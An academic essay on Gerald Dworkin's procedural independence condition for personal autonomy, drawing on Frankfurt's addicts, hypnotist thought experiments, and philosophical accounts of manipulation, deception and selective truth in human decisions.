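# Dworkin's procedural independence condition and the influences that shape what people endorse

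## Autonomy as endorsing one's own desires

Personal autonomy is a person's government of her own life. The word joins the Greek for "self" and "law", and it first described cities that made their own laws. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003), an autonomous person acts on considerations and desires that belong to her authentic self and do not simply come to her from outside. Doctors, teachers and judges care about autonomy largely because it limits paternalism, which is interference with someone for her own good. A patient may refuse an operation that everyone around her thinks she needs, and the usual defence of her right to refuse is that the decision is hers.

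In the early 1970s the American philosophers Harry Frankfurt and Gerald Dworkin gave much the same account of what makes a decision a person's own. They proposed that a desire is her own when she reflects on it and approves of it. Dworkin later added a second requirement, procedural independence, which concerns how she came to approve.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) compares a person who fails to govern herself to a president whose generals tell her which laws to sign. The president clearly does not govern, because she and the generals are different people. But an addict's craving and the wish to be rid of it are both states of the addict's own mind. A theory of autonomy therefore has to explain how a motive can be part of a person's mind and still count as an outside force.

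### Freedom of action and Kant's moral autonomy

Autonomy differs from freedom of action, which is roughly the ability to do what one wants. If someone locks a man in his study without his noticing, and he stays all evening because he wants to finish a chapter, he is not free to leave. His wish to finish the chapter is still as much his own as it would be with the door open. A smoker who can easily buy cigarettes is free to do what he wants, but he may wish he did not have the craving. Questions about autonomy begin with problems like his, which lie in the desire itself.

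Moral philosophers also use "autonomy" in an older sense. For the eighteenth-century philosopher Immanuel Kant, autonomy is the will's capacity to give itself the moral law, and a person exercises it by acting on principles that any rational being could will. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy*, Kant excluded feelings, habits and inclinations from autonomous decisions, along with every circumstance that distinguishes one person from another. For Kant, a woman who takes up sculpture because she loves working in clay acts on an inclination, and so under a law that her will did not make. A theorist of personal autonomy may consider her a model of self-government. The theorist may say the same of a swindler who has thought hard about his life and likes it, since personal autonomy does not require anyone to be good.

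### Frankfurt's addicts

Frankfurt set out his view in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), an essay on free will and what makes a creature a person. Later writers applied its ideas to autonomy. Watson reprinted the essay in *Free Will* (1982) alongside a rival theory of his own.

Frankfurt's essay starts from the fact that people have desires about their desires. A first-order desire is a desire to do or have something, such as a desire to take up sculpture. A second-order desire is a desire to have, or not to have, some first-order desire. Frankfurt imagines a physician who treats addicts and thinks he would help them better if he knew what it was like to crave the drug. The physician wants to want the drug, but he does not want to take it and may even make sure he cannot. By contrast, someone who wants to be motivated by a desire to concentrate on his work wants that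 desire to be the one that gets him working. Frankfurt calls this second kind of wish a "second-order volition", and he uses "will" for the first-order desire that actually moves a person to act. In his view, nothing without second-order volitions is a person, however well it reasons.

He then describes addicts who have the same physiological condition and all give in to it. The unwilling addict hates his addiction. He wants the drug and also wants to refrain, but he is not neutral between the two desires. He wants the desire to refrain to be the one that moves him, and he struggles for it and loses. Both desires are literally his, but by siding with one he makes it more truly his own, so he can intelligibly say that a force other than his own drove him to the drug.

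A second addict, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, has the same craving and perhaps the same urge to refrain, but he does not care which one he acts on. He may plan skillfully how to get the drug, but he acts on whichever desire is stronger.

The willing addict is delighted with his condition and would take steps to renew the craving if it began to fade. Frankfurt holds that the man's will is not free, because the craving would make him take the drug whether he liked it or not. But Frankfurt also holds that he takes the drug freely and of his own free will, since the craving is also effective because he wants it to be.

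Theories of autonomy that follow Frankfurt tend to accept the second half of the verdict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a strict version on which an addict who would rather resist fails to govern herself, while an addict who has no objection to her addiction governs herself even though she could not stop. Many readers will find this hard to accept, but it follows directly from the idea that autonomy depends on a person's attitude towards her own motives.

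### Why endorsement looked like a good test

Endorsement here means a person's approval, on reflection, of one of her own desires or aims. It has two strengths as a test of which desires are her own. It explains how an unwilling addict's craving can be alien to him without belonging to anyone else, since he need only repudiate it. It also matches common judgments about when to interfere with people. Most of us hesitate to honour a choice that the chooser regards as a lapse, but want to protect one that expresses values she holds on reflection, even if we do not share them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy places this thought at the root of both Frankfurt's and Dworkin's accounts.

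A novice entering a silent order and a trader who lives for the next deal both pass the test, provided that each approves of what drives him. Philosophers call accounts that use this kind of test procedural or content-neutral. The neutrality matters politically because, if autonomy required particular values, officials could invoke it to override the choices of devout or deferential people. Critics doubt that someone who has placed herself wholly under another person's command can be governing herself, however freely she chose to do it. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, their alternative risks limiting autonomy to ways of life that are acceptable from a particular political or theoretical outlook.

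A person can be autonomous even though her desires have outside causes. Everyone gets their first wants and standards from their parents, schools, language and era, so a theory that required desires without outside causes would leave nobody autonomous. On this point Frankfurt was arguing against Roderick Chisholm, an American philosopher who held that a free agent starts a chain of events that no earlier event caused. Frankfurt objected that Chisholm had given no reason to think a man performs this miracle when he moves his hand but a rabbit does not when it moves its leg. He also asked why anyone should want this power, since a person who had it would notice no difference in her experience. In his own view, causes that began before a person's birth could give her exactly the will she wants, and she would lack no freedom. Applied to autonomy, this means that a daughter of musicians who becomes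 a musician can be autonomous even if her ambition came from her parents, as long as she approves of it.

Frankfurt and Dworkin both called the approving attitude "identification", and the word's ambiguity is a weak point in their accounts. A person can identify with a trait merely by admitting that it is part of her, as an addict may do with an addiction that controls him. If identifying means approving, the test is oddly strict, because a short-tempered man may disapprove of his temper even though it may be as authentically his as anything about him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists this among the most prominent objections to the approach. The theory still needs the approving sense, because mere acknowledgement would not distinguish the unwilling addict from the willing one. It is probably better to treat approval as a test of which desires have authority when a person decides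 what to do, and to leave open whether it also determines which traits make up her character.

### Competence, authenticity and scope

Endorsing one's own desires is only part of what theorists require for autonomy. They usually divide the requirements into competence and authenticity. Competence covers abilities such as reasoning and self-control, along with freedom from serious pathology and systematic self-deception. Authenticity concerns the relation between a person and her motives. On Frankfurt's and Dworkin's accounts, that relation is endorsement, meaning that she identifies with the desires that move her.

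Frankfurt's cases help distinguish competence conditions on autonomy from authenticity conditions. The wanton who plots cleverly to get his drug can reason well, but he has no authentic relation to his motives. The willing addict endorses his desire for the drug but has no self-control over it, so whether he is autonomous depends on whether a theory requires competence as well as authenticity, and how much. Procedural independence is an authenticity condition. It specifies when an endorsement is good enough to make a desire the person's own, and someone who reasons very well may still have endorsements that fail it.

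Claims about autonomy also differ in scope. They may be local, about one desire or area of conduct, or global, about a person's life as a whole. The standard example is the addicted smoker who manages her career, friendships and money well but cannot control her smoking. Dworkin leaned towards the global use, since he thought of freedom as a matter of particular acts and autonomy as a feature of persons over time. Both uses are legitimate, but they support different conclusions. If someone tampers with a single desire, the victim is usually not autonomous with respect to that desire, but it would be insulting to treat her as incapable of running the rest of her life. An upbringing that fixed every standard by which a person judges herself would raise the question of whether she is autonomous in her life as a whole.

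### The hypnotist

Suppose a hypnotist plants in a lawyer a desire to give up law and take up sculpture, and does nothing else to her. She wakes with an urge she can't explain, asks herself whether she wants to act on it, and finds that she does not. She is like the unwilling addict, and the endorsement test correctly implies that the desire is not her own.

A more thorough hypnotist plants both the lawyer's desire to sculpt and her approval of it. When she wakes, she notices the desire, thinks it over and is glad to have it. She feels no conflict and would resist anyone who offered to cure her. By the endorsement test, the desire is as much hers as if she had developed it over ten years of evening classes. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the "Problem of Manipulation" and traces it to the ahistorical character of Frankfurt's account, which covers how a person's desires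 relate to one another at a given moment but not how they came to relate that way. The hypnotist's victim passes the test for the same reason the musicians' daughter did, which is that the test ignores where desires come from. Requiring competence does not exclude her case either, since she may reason as well as before.

In Aldous Huxley's 1932 novel *Brave New World*, the state conditions people from infancy to love the place it assigns them. Watson asked whether these people might have exactly the second-order volitions that Frankfurt required, and concluded that brainwashing and indoctrination seem to need a different treatment from compulsive desires. In a note he conceded that the objection applies equally to his own theory, on which a free person acts on what she values. The problem is therefore not specific to second-order desires. Someone who can instill a desire about a desire can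 presumably instill a value too, and a test that considers only a person's present state of mind will miss both. Critics of the approach make the same point about oppression, which can distort a person's judgments about herself as thoroughly as her everyday choices.

One response is to accept the result. Frankfurt considered a willing addict whom someone else had deliberately addicted, and suggested that both may be fully responsible for the drug-taking, though neither is solely responsible. He compared them to two people who flick separate switches for the same light at the same instant. This is a reasonable view of responsibility, but it is less helpful as an account of autonomy. The lawyer may be responsible for abandoning her clients even if it is doubtful that she, rather than the hypnotist, set the course of her life.

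Anderson, in *Disputing Autonomy* (2008), calls Frankfurt's kind of theory structural and Dworkin's procedural. In *The Concept of Autonomy*, Dworkin (1981) kept the demand that a person identify with what motivates her and added that the process of identification must meet certain procedural constraints. Adding a third level of approval would not have ruled out manipulation, since a hypnotist could plant that approval as well.

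## What Dworkin's procedural independence condition says

Dworkin approached the condition in *Autonomy and Behavior Control* (1976), an essay on psychological technology, and gave it its best-known form in his 1981 article. He returned to it in his book *The Theory and Practice of Autonomy* (1988). His wording changed across these publications, and the changes affect which influences the condition excludes.

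### Authenticity plus procedural independence

In the 1981 article, Dworkin offered what he called the full formula for autonomy. A person is autonomous if he identifies with his desires, goals and values, and if no influence has made "the process of identification in some way alien to the individual". The first clause is the authenticity condition. The second is procedural independence, which requires that the way a person came to endorse a desire not make the endorsement alien to her. Christman's survey of theories of autonomy, *Constructing the Inner Citadel* (1988), presents the formula as Dworkin's version of a model he shares with Frankfurt.

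Dworkin expresses the need for the second clause by saying that someone's motives can be "hers" without being "her own". Samantha Vice's thesis *Personal Autonomy: Philosophy and Literature* (1999) illustrates the difference with a wife who sincerely devotes her life to her husband's comfort because she has never learned that she could live otherwise. The desire is hers in the sense that it belongs to her mental history and moves her to act, and she is content with it. Vice denies that it is her own, because she did not control its origin or, perhaps, its survival.

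Dworkin accepted that control over origins can't be the whole requirement, since nobody would meet it. In the 1976 essay he argued that a person who cannot adopt her motives from scratch can still judge them "after the fact". His condition therefore applies to the endorsement and leaves open how the desire began. Suppose the hypnotist plants only the lawyer's desire to sculpt. She takes a class, finds out how little sculptors earn, and decides after a year of clear thinking that she is glad of the desire. It is now her own. By contrast, a man who has loved gambling since boyhood fails the condition if a hypnotist makes him approve of it, because his endorsement was planted even though his desire was not.

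Vice reads procedural independence as a limit that rules out certain ways of coming to endorse a desire but does not prescribe a correct way. Past compulsion need not permanently prevent a person from meeting the condition. On Vice's reading, someone who grew up in a closed sect but kept the ability to criticise its teachings may later endorse some of them independently.

### The influences Dworkin lists

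Dworkin's formula for the condition does not list the influences it rules out, though summaries often describe it as freedom from manipulation, deception and coercion. He gives examples elsewhere, which vary and are not meant to be exhaustive. In the 1976 essay they are manipulation, deception and the withholding of relevant information. In the main text of the 1988 book they are hypnotic suggestion, manipulation, coercive persuasion and subliminal influence, and in its epilogue they are hypnotic suggestion and "various modes of deception".

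The common summary leaves out withheld information, which matters for cases like the contented wife. If her family kept her from hearing about women who lived differently, they interfered with her endorsement without lying to her. If nobody hid anything and she grew up where everyone lived alike, it is much less clear that Dworkin's examples cover her.

The summary also broadens what Dworkin wrote about coercion. The term "coercive persuasion" comes from research on prisoners whose captors tried to change their convictions, and it describes pressure on what a person believes and values. A mugger who says "your money or your life" gives his victim a reason to hand over her purse, but he doesn't change her standards for judging her own motives.

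### Three tests of an independent endorsement

Dworkin's examples don't explain what makes an influence improper. His texts contain three answers to that question, though he does not separate them himself.

Under the formula's alienation test, an endorsement fails if the process that led to it is alien to the person. The word "alien" is hard to interpret. Frankfurt's unwilling addict knows that he treats his craving as alien, because he is fighting it. The lawyer whose hypnotist planted both her desire and her approval feels no such conflict. If an alien process were one that felt foreign, she would pass the test, and the second clause of the formula would add little to the first. Dworkin must mean that a process can be alien to someone who is entirely comfortable with its result, but the formula includes no account of what makes such a process alien.

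In 1981, after giving the formula, Dworkin wrote that spelling out procedural independence requires distinguishing the ways of influencing people's "reflective and critical faculties" that subvert them from those that promote and improve them. In the 1988 book he insisted that this distinction not be ad hoc, so a philosopher cannot simply list the influences she dislikes. The faculties test allows a great deal of influence. A teacher who shows a student how to spot a bad argument may permanently change what he approves of, and by this test she has made him more independent.

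In the epilogue, Dworkin gives a responsibility test that contrasts a person influenced by hypnotic suggestion or deception with one influenced by "true information and modes of rational inquiry." In the first case, he writes, we think of someone else as responsible for the person's reasoning and conclusions. He calls this a practical distinction, not a metaphysical one. Hypnosis and argument both cause beliefs, so the difference must lie in how we treat the people they influence.

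The tests give the same result for the thorough hypnotist but not in every case. An illness might leave a cautious man reckless and delighted with his recklessness. The illness has damaged his critical faculties, and the process that led to his approval is plausibly alien to him. But nobody else was involved, so nobody else is responsible for his conclusions. The responsibility test works for influences that come from other people but fails in this case, so it is best treated as a sign that something has gone wrong, not as a definition of independence.

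The case of an apprentice potter raises the reverse problem. Her master trains her eye so well that she comes to approve of exactly the work he approves of. She sees more than she did before, which counts in her favour under the faculties test. Yet her master might fairly get much of the credit or blame for her judgments. Dworkin would presumably answer that the master taught her by rational means, so she is responsible for her conclusions. That seems right if she can now find fault with his pots, but less convincing if she has only learned to share his taste.

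Deception raises a further question about what an influence has to impair. Suppose a friend tells the lawyer that strangers have bought her first sculptures, when in fact the friend bought them all. Encouraged, she reflects carefully and endorses her wish to leave the law. Her critical faculties still work properly, so on a strict reading of the faculties test the lie has not subverted them, although Dworkin plainly means deception to count as undermining procedural independence.

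The epilogue handles the case better, because there Dworkin speaks of modes of evaluation that "interfere with the rationality of higher-order reflection". A lie can spoil one piece of reflection without damaging the ability to reflect. But "rationality" must then cover the information the lawyer reasons from as well as the steps she takes, since she may reason flawlessly from what her friend told her. On Christman's account, a person can meet the authenticity condition without having good reasons to approve of her desire, so any requirement on the quality of her thinking must be part of procedural independence.

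### Drugs, conditioning and surgery

Dworkin first took up these questions when researchers were claiming new power over human behaviour. In his 1976 essay, he lists four methods: operant conditioning (shaping behaviour through rewards and penalties), psychotropic drugs, electrical stimulation of the brain, and psychosurgery. Advocates claimed that such methods were effective and morally legitimate. Some theorists also claimed that a science of behaviour could do without notions such as free will, dignity and autonomy.

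Dworkin treated the practical and theoretical issues as linked because people's views about what they may do to one another reflect their views about whether autonomy exists and is worth having. If autonomy is neither possible nor desirable, it hardly matters whether a drug affects it differently from an argument. If it is both possible and desirable, how and how much various techniques affect it may be crucial to deciding which ones people may use on one another. He framed the question as a comparison of kinds and degrees, so a method would not automatically be wrong because it is physical or technological.

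The faculties test supports this, since two psychotropic drugs can have opposite effects on a patient's independence. A heavy sedative may leave her unable to weigh any decision, while a drug that clears a psychosis may restore that ability. Psychosurgery needs a stronger justification than most drugs because its damage may be permanent. Conditioning is harder to classify. A smoker who rewards herself for each day without a cigarette is using it to serve an aim she already endorses. If a factory owner uses the same technique to make workers love their jobs when they would rather not, they acquire a desire they disapprove of and fail the authenticity condition. Procedural independence becomes relevant only if the conditioning also makes them glad to love their jobs.

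A method can also be wrong without damaging anyone's autonomy in Dworkin's sense. Christman distinguishes the psychological condition of governing oneself from the right to have others respect it. He describes parents who secretly buy their adolescent daughter's clothes and car, and choose where she will live, to surprise her. They don't stop her from examining her own tastes and identifying with them, but they treat her as if she could not do this adequately herself. A doctor would similarly wrong a patient by curing her delusions when she had refused the treatment while well, even though the cure improved her ability to judge. Dworkin's condition can help us compare methods of control, but whether anyone may use them without permission is a further question.

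### Ulysses and the willing slave

Procedural independence allows a person to put herself under someone else's direction. Dworkin rejected the view that autonomy requires substantive independence, a stronger condition under which a person's choices must not subject her to the direction of others, whatever she endorses.

Dworkin's best-known example is Odysseus, who wants to hear the sirens, whose song lures sailors onto the rocks. He orders his crew to tie him to the mast and to ignore any later order to release him. When the singing starts, he strains at the ropes and signals to be let go, but the crew row on. At that moment he has almost no freedom of action, and other people decide where he goes. But he regards the desire to steer for the rocks as alien to him, and by holding him the crew carry out his own decision about how his life should go. A theory that required substantive independence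 at every moment would count this arrangement against his autonomy, even though he used it to keep control.

The example also shows what procedural independence still requires. In Homer, the sorceress Circe warns Ulysses about the sirens and suggests the ropes. If she had invented the danger to leave him helpless on his own deck, he would still have ordered his crew to tie him up, and approved of the order just as firmly. But his endorsement would have rested on a lie, so Dworkin's condition would exclude it.

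Dworkin's general argument, as Vice reports it, is that requiring substantive independence would make loyalty, commitment and love inconsistent with autonomy, because nobody could autonomously choose to live as God or a community directs. He also held that a fundamental moral concept has to be one that people can share. They are unlikely to agree on a conception that favours some ways of life, since there are many ways to give a life shape and meaning. So he accepted that an autonomous person can be "a tyrant or a slave", or a follower as easily as a leader. He expected people who regularly examine their own values to be suspicious of unquestioning obedience, but he thought this was a psychological tendency rather than part of the definition of autonomy.

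The argument from loyalty is strong against a blanket ban on submitting to others, but weaker as a defence of the claim that a willing slave can be autonomous. Ulysses is untied once the ship has passed the sirens, and a nun or a loyal friend can usually reconsider, but a slave who changes his mind cannot act on it. Vice points out that Dworkin himself took autonomy to include the power to make one's decisions effective, which a willing slave gives up. One could say that the slave autonomously accepted slavery and then ceased to govern his life, but this concedes a good deal to Dworkin's critics.

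Walsh, in *Substantive or Procedural Autonomy* (2023), takes up the same puzzle, asking how a concept of choice can explain the choice not to choose. She keeps the conditions of autonomy content-neutral and applies them to a person's past, present and future. This offers a way to distinguish Ulysses from the slave without judging whose way of life is acceptable, since only Ulysses will be able to choose again.

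Vice thinks Dworkin's neutrality about content is a mistake, and she argues from two novels whose main characters, in her view, meet both of his conditions but are not autonomous. One is Isabel Archer in Henry James's *The Portrait of a Lady*, an intelligent woman who falls under another person's malevolent control and cannot act on her values. Isabel is a doubtful counterexample because her friend Madame Merle steers her into marriage while hiding that she is the mother of the husband's daughter, and Dworkin's examples include deception and withheld information.

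Stevens, the butler in Kazuo Ishiguro's *The Remains of the Day*, is the harder case. He gives his life to serving a lord whose judgment proves disastrous, and nobody tricks him into his ideal of service. Dworkin would have to say either that Stevens governs himself badly or that his upbringing in service weakened his ability to question that ideal. The second answer depends on how well Stevens can question his ideal, whether or not he ever does.

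### From identifying with a motive to being able to question it

In the 1988 book, Dworkin dropped the demand that a person actually identify with what moves her. He did so partly in response to objections, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy*. Autonomy now required the capacity to ask whether one will identify with or reject one's reasons for acting. In a fuller definition, Dworkin added the ability to act on the answer, either by identifying with one's first-order desires or by changing them. An unwilling addict who can ask the question but cannot change his craving has only part of this capacity.

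Vice reports two reasons for the change. First, Dworkin thought of autonomy as a feature of a whole life and did not want it to come and go with a person's moods, as it would if she approved of her ambition on Monday and despised it by Thursday. Second, he argued that brainwashing and manipulation damage a person's ability to make or reject identifications, and that this matters rather than which identifications the person ends up with.

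Vice objects that a capacity has little value to someone who never uses it, and that if the capacity were enough, a person could count as autonomous while outside forces controlled her whole life. Vice would keep the requirement of actual identification and answer Dworkin's worry about time by arguing that an autonomous person need not reassess a motive each time she acts on it, because she may have settled her view of it long ago. This reply is sensible and may be all that Dworkin needed.

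After the change, procedural independence depends on whether an influence damaged a general ability, rather than on the history of one endorsement. The theory therefore becomes more lenient towards the friend who lied about the sculptures. The lawyer can still question her new career, and would if she learned the truth, so a single lie does not stop her from being an autonomous person. The theory becomes stricter about an upbringing that leaves a child unable to question anything, even if most of what the child approves of is sensible.

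A thorough hypnotist is a problem for Dworkin's new definition of autonomy. His victim can ask herself whether she wants to be a sculptor, but she will always get the answer he planted. If autonomy required only the ability to ask, she would count as autonomous, even though her case is the reason a second condition was needed. Dworkin therefore needs the stronger capacity he described when he discussed interference, which includes being able to reject the desire. But to find out whether she could reject it, we have to know what the hypnotist did to her, and the new definition leaves out that history. Vice notes that Dworkin's statement of the capacity does not mention procedural independence, and that the philosopher Alfred Mele thought this statement made autonomy look wholly internal.

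Dworkin kept the condition, though. In the epilogue to the same book, he still describes second-order evaluations as "procedurally independent" or not, so he is still judging particular acts of approval. The two ideas probably fit together best if having the capacity makes someone an autonomous person and each use of it must be procedurally independent.

Dworkin described the essays in the book as the middle of a research programme, and a better understanding of the difference between independent and dependent evaluations as perhaps the most crucial problem still to solve. People believe that hypnosis differs from honest argument even before they do any philosophy. Dworkin wanted to make explicit the criteria they use to tell the two apart, which the epilogue lists as remaining work.

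## Manipulation, deception and coercion as causes of an endorsement

Philosophers usually study manipulation, deception and coercion as ways of getting people to act. Procedural independence concerns these influences only when they also change what a person approves of. If a salesman nags a customer into buying a carpet and she despises herself for giving in, he has not changed what she approves of.

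The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) gives the example of Irving, who wants Tonya to drop her plan in favour of his, and lists ten tactics he might try. Sulking or nagging would probably get him only her compliance. But if he makes her feel guilty for preferring her own plan, she comes to disapprove of a preference she used to be content with. If he makes her doubt her judgment so that she relies on his advice, he affects everything she endorses for as long as the doubt lasts. These methods are far milder than the thorough hypnotist's reprogramming, but they too can change what a person endorses.

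### Bypassing reason and hidden influence

Manipulation is, roughly, influence that works by bypassing or misusing a person's judgment. Philosophers disagree about how to make this precise, and each of the main definitions has counterexamples.

On one definition, manipulation bypasses the target's rational deliberation. This fits the popular picture of hypnosis and subliminal advertising, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls that picture of their power wildly exaggerated. The definition would also explain how an endorsement can be alien, since the person's reasoning had no part in producing it. But it excludes all of Irving's tactics, because none of them bypasses Tonya's deliberation entirely. Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, describes a sceptical presidential candidate who quotes Scripture to attract religious voters. His plan depends on their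 reasoning, because they must infer that he is like them and treat that as a reason to vote for him.

A looser version, which counts any non-rational influence as manipulation, is too broad. Graphic pictures of diseased lungs may put a smoker off cigarettes without telling him anything new, and a man who dresses up for an interview gives the panel little evidence of what he is usually like. Few people would call either manipulative. If non-rational influence were enough to violate procedural independence, hardly any endorsement would meet the condition.

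Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, meaning influence that a person is not aware of and could not easily become aware of. This could help explain how endorsements go wrong, because a person cannot reflect critically on an influence she never notices. But people usually notice guilt trips, nagging and peer pressure. Some philosophers reply that the manipulator need only hide his intentions, but teenagers who press a friend to smoke make their intentions plain. The friend may know what they want and still come to think better of smokers, and of himself for becoming one. Awareness gives him a chance to resist, but it doesn't guarantee that his approval is independent.

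### Trickery and pressure

Robert Noggle proposed in 1996 that manipulation is an attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals that govern them. A belief should be true, attention should go to what matters for the choice at hand, and an emotion should suit the situation. Shakespeare's Iago manipulates Othello by giving him false beliefs and unwarranted suspicion and jealousy. *Interpersonal Manipulation* calls this trickery account the most influential account of manipulation, but argues that it fails where it matters most.

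The trickery account explains better than the others how manipulation can produce an endorsement. People judge their desires partly by how they feel about them, so someone who induces a misplaced emotion can change that judgment. Tonya's excessive guilt makes her see her own plan as selfish, and she rejects it after what seems to her an honest examination of conscience.

Tom Sawyer's fence is a harder case for the account. Tom has to whitewash a fence, pretends to enjoy it, and soon has friends paying him for a turn. Greenspan, discussing what is wrong with manipulation, points out that Tom misleads them about his own enthusiasm but not about what the job involves. They pick up his apparent feelings and come to value the work. If painting a fence is in fact good fun, their enthusiasm is appropriate and doesn't fall short of any ideal. Greenspan thinks the case differs from ordinary infectious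 enthusiasm mainly because Tom plotted the transfer of feeling to serve an end his friends would not otherwise have shared.

Defenders of the account also disagree about whose ideals matter. Noggle (1996) holds that the manipulator's own ideals do. On this view, a preacher who sincerely believes that dancing deserves terror does not manipulate a girl by terrifying her about it, but a cynic who preaches the same sermon does. Yet the girl comes to disapprove of her wish to dance in the same way in both cases. A purely objective standard treats the two cases alike, but it requires some way of settling how much fear dancing deserves.

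Charm, nagging and emotional blackmail need not involve a faulty belief or feeling, so other writers treat manipulation as pressure that falls short of coercion. In their 1986 history of informed consent, Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King described a doctor who lets a patient see that he will be upset if she refuses a drug. She takes it to keep on good terms with him, although he hasn't convinced her. The pressure definition excludes Iago, who mostly applies no pressure, and its supporters usually say only that pressure is one form of manipulation.

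The patient's case also shows that pressure often does not change what people endorse. Noggle's more recent theory, which treats all manipulation as inducing mistakes, supports this. On that theory, pressure gets people to act against their better judgment, while trickery gives them faulty mental states. Someone who acts against her better judgment does not approve of what moves her. So if Noggle is right, manipulative pressure as such produces weak-willed action, and only trickery directly threatens procedural independence. Pressure can still shape approval over time, as when a patient who has given way at every appointment starts to pride herself on being no trouble.

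Other philosophers doubt that any definition will cover all the cases. Felicia Ackerman argued in 1995 that manipulation is connected with features such as deceptiveness, pressure and playing on non-rational impulses, but that none is sufficient and no single one is necessary. This need not matter much for Dworkin's condition, which has to identify influences that spoil an endorsement. Those influences may be only part of what people call manipulation.

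### Manipulation by good reasons

Some cases of manipulation seem to leave an endorsement undamaged. Gorin argues that a person can manipulate someone while giving her only good reasons and sound arguments. In one of his examples, a man plans to tell an outrageous lie in two months. To win his victim's trust, he spends that time giving her sensible advice, making true and easily checked claims, and criticising people who lie. Then he has to leave the country for good and never tells the lie. If she later found his diary, she could reasonably conclude that he had been manipulating her all along, even though he had engaged her reason fully and everything he told her was true.

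In another of Gorin's examples, a presidential candidate cares only about global warming. She adopts whatever other policies the polls favour, argues for them persuasively, wins, and pursues emissions policies that most of her voters oppose. Gorin adds that the popular policies may also be the right ones, in which case the voters supported them for good reasons.

In a third case, Jacques believes that without God life would be meaningless and he would have no reason to live. His cousin James, who stands to inherit, presents him with the strongest arguments against God's existence, and Jacques kills himself. A critic could reply that James exploited a bad reason that Jacques already accepted, since the absence of God may not justify suicide. Gorin answers with the other two cases, in which people act on reasons that are good by any standard.

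Gorin's judgment that these people are manipulators is plausible, but their victims' endorsements seem independent. A voter whom the candidate convinced to favour better schools has considered true information and weighed it properly, which would meet the standard in Dworkin's epilogue. The candidate misused his support for her own purposes, and he can fairly resent that without giving up his views on schools. So "freedom from manipulation" is too strong a summary of procedural independence if it covers every manipulative act.

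Manipulation can improve a person's capacity to endorse things independently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a teacher who manipulates a student into taking a class that strengthens her skills of critical self-reflection. The student's original reason for enrolling may be suspect, but she is now better able to decide whether she is glad to be in the class.

### Lies and honest mistakes

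To deceive someone is to intentionally get her to believe something the deceiver thinks is false. A lie does this by assertion. Deception produces an endorsement by giving a person some of the beliefs she relies on when she judges her desire. The friend who secretly bought the lawyer's sculptures deceived the lawyer in this way.

Suppose that, without the friend's interference, strangers would have bought just as many sculptures within the month. The lawyer would then have endorsed her new career on true information. Her actual endorsement was still not independent when she formed it, because Dworkin's condition concerns how she came to approve, and she did so because of the lie. This is easy to repair, since if she still approves once real buyers appear, her endorsement rests on real sales. A lie that she heard but gave no weight to does not compromise her independence, because it is not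 part of how she came to approve.

Whether a false belief has to come from a deceiver is more controversial. Taylor (2024), in *Informed Consent, Autonomy, False Beliefs, and Ignorance*, compares three physicians whose patients will each take a drug for high blood pressure only if it has no sexual side effects. The first knows that the drug commonly causes erectile dysfunction but tells the patient that it does not. The second says the same thing and believes it. The third hands over a list of side effects, compiled by someone else, that accidentally omits this one. She knows about the omission but is too lazy to mention it, and doesn't care whether the patient takes the drug. All three patients take it, falsely believing that it has no sexual side effects.

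Taylor argues that the lying physician takes over her patient's decision, but the lazy physician does not. The liar has decided what her patient will do and has arranged his beliefs accordingly, so she would lie again if he asked her directly, whereas the lazy physician would answer truthfully. On Taylor's view, one person usurps another's autonomy by intending to control his decision and succeeding. Ignorance or error alone does not have this effect.

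Dworkin himself seems to have leaned towards the opposite view. In a 2023 essay on lying, which Taylor discusses, he considered Sarah Buss's argument about people who act because they wrongly think that doing so will avoid some outcome. Buss argues that, in an obvious sense, such a person has not authorised what she is really doing. Dworkin called this the strongest reason for thinking that deception prevents a decision from being one's own. He also saw that the argument applies to false beliefs that nobody planted.

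Taylor has two replies to this view. He describes Seamus, who grew up in Scotland and learned from cartoons that raccoons are the size of chipmunks. When Seamus sees ordinary raccoons in America, he calls the police to report monsters. Taylor says that facts about raccoons cannot settle whether Seamus directed himself to make the call, but that a liar's intentions are different because they are about her victim's beliefs. This argument is inconclusive because the falsity of Seamus's belief is a fact about his mind as well as about raccoons.

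The other reply is stronger. Suppose someone agrees to date Jill without knowing that Jack, whom he would prefer, is available. If ignorance of any fact that would have changed his mind undermined his autonomy, he would be autonomous only when he happened to choose the best option open to him, which people rarely do.

A defender of Buss's argument could restrict it to mistakes about what the person is choosing, and leave out ignorance of the alternatives. Taylor himself draws a similar line for consent. He says that a woman who thinks a biopsy involves only a tube down her throat has not consented to an incision, even though she was autonomous in trying to consent.

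Taylor's distinction between liars and honest informants seems right for procedural independence. An honest informant's mistake can make a person's endorsement badly founded, but if the endorsement is not the person's own, it is hard to say whose it is. If the informant lied, the endorsement would obviously be the liar's.

A lie can also protect an endorsement a person already has. *Respectful Lying (2016)* argues that lying to a competent person can sometimes respect her autonomy, when the truth would undermine her choices. A compulsive gambler might ask his wife to tell him there is no money in the house even when there is some. If she later does so, she deceives him but serves an aim he endorsed before the lie.

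### Selective truth

Someone can also steer a person's approval without saying anything false. In another of Gorin's cases, a ninety-year-old patient with at most six months to live wants an expensive treatment for a minor ailment. Her doctor has already decided not to provide it but doesn't want to hurt her by saying so. He tells her that 10 percent of patients do not survive the treatment, rather than that 90 percent do. Both statements are true and they are equivalent, but the one he chooses leads her to judge the treatment too risky and "refuse" it. She now approves of the plan he wanted and thinks the idea was hers. The doctor has exploited a bias she already had, without planting a fear or disturbing her reasoning.

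Selective truth is a general problem because every speaker must choose what to say. Even a doctor who gives both figures must put one first. Some defenders of nudges, which are subtle, non-coercive ways of steering choices, conclude that choosing the order deliberately cannot be manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers with an analogy. Passengers on a crowded subway train inevitably bump into one another, but this does not excuse a man who deliberately bumps a rival for a job out of the closing door. Likewise, a doctor must put her words in some order, but this does not justify choosing an order to defeat the patient's own wishes.

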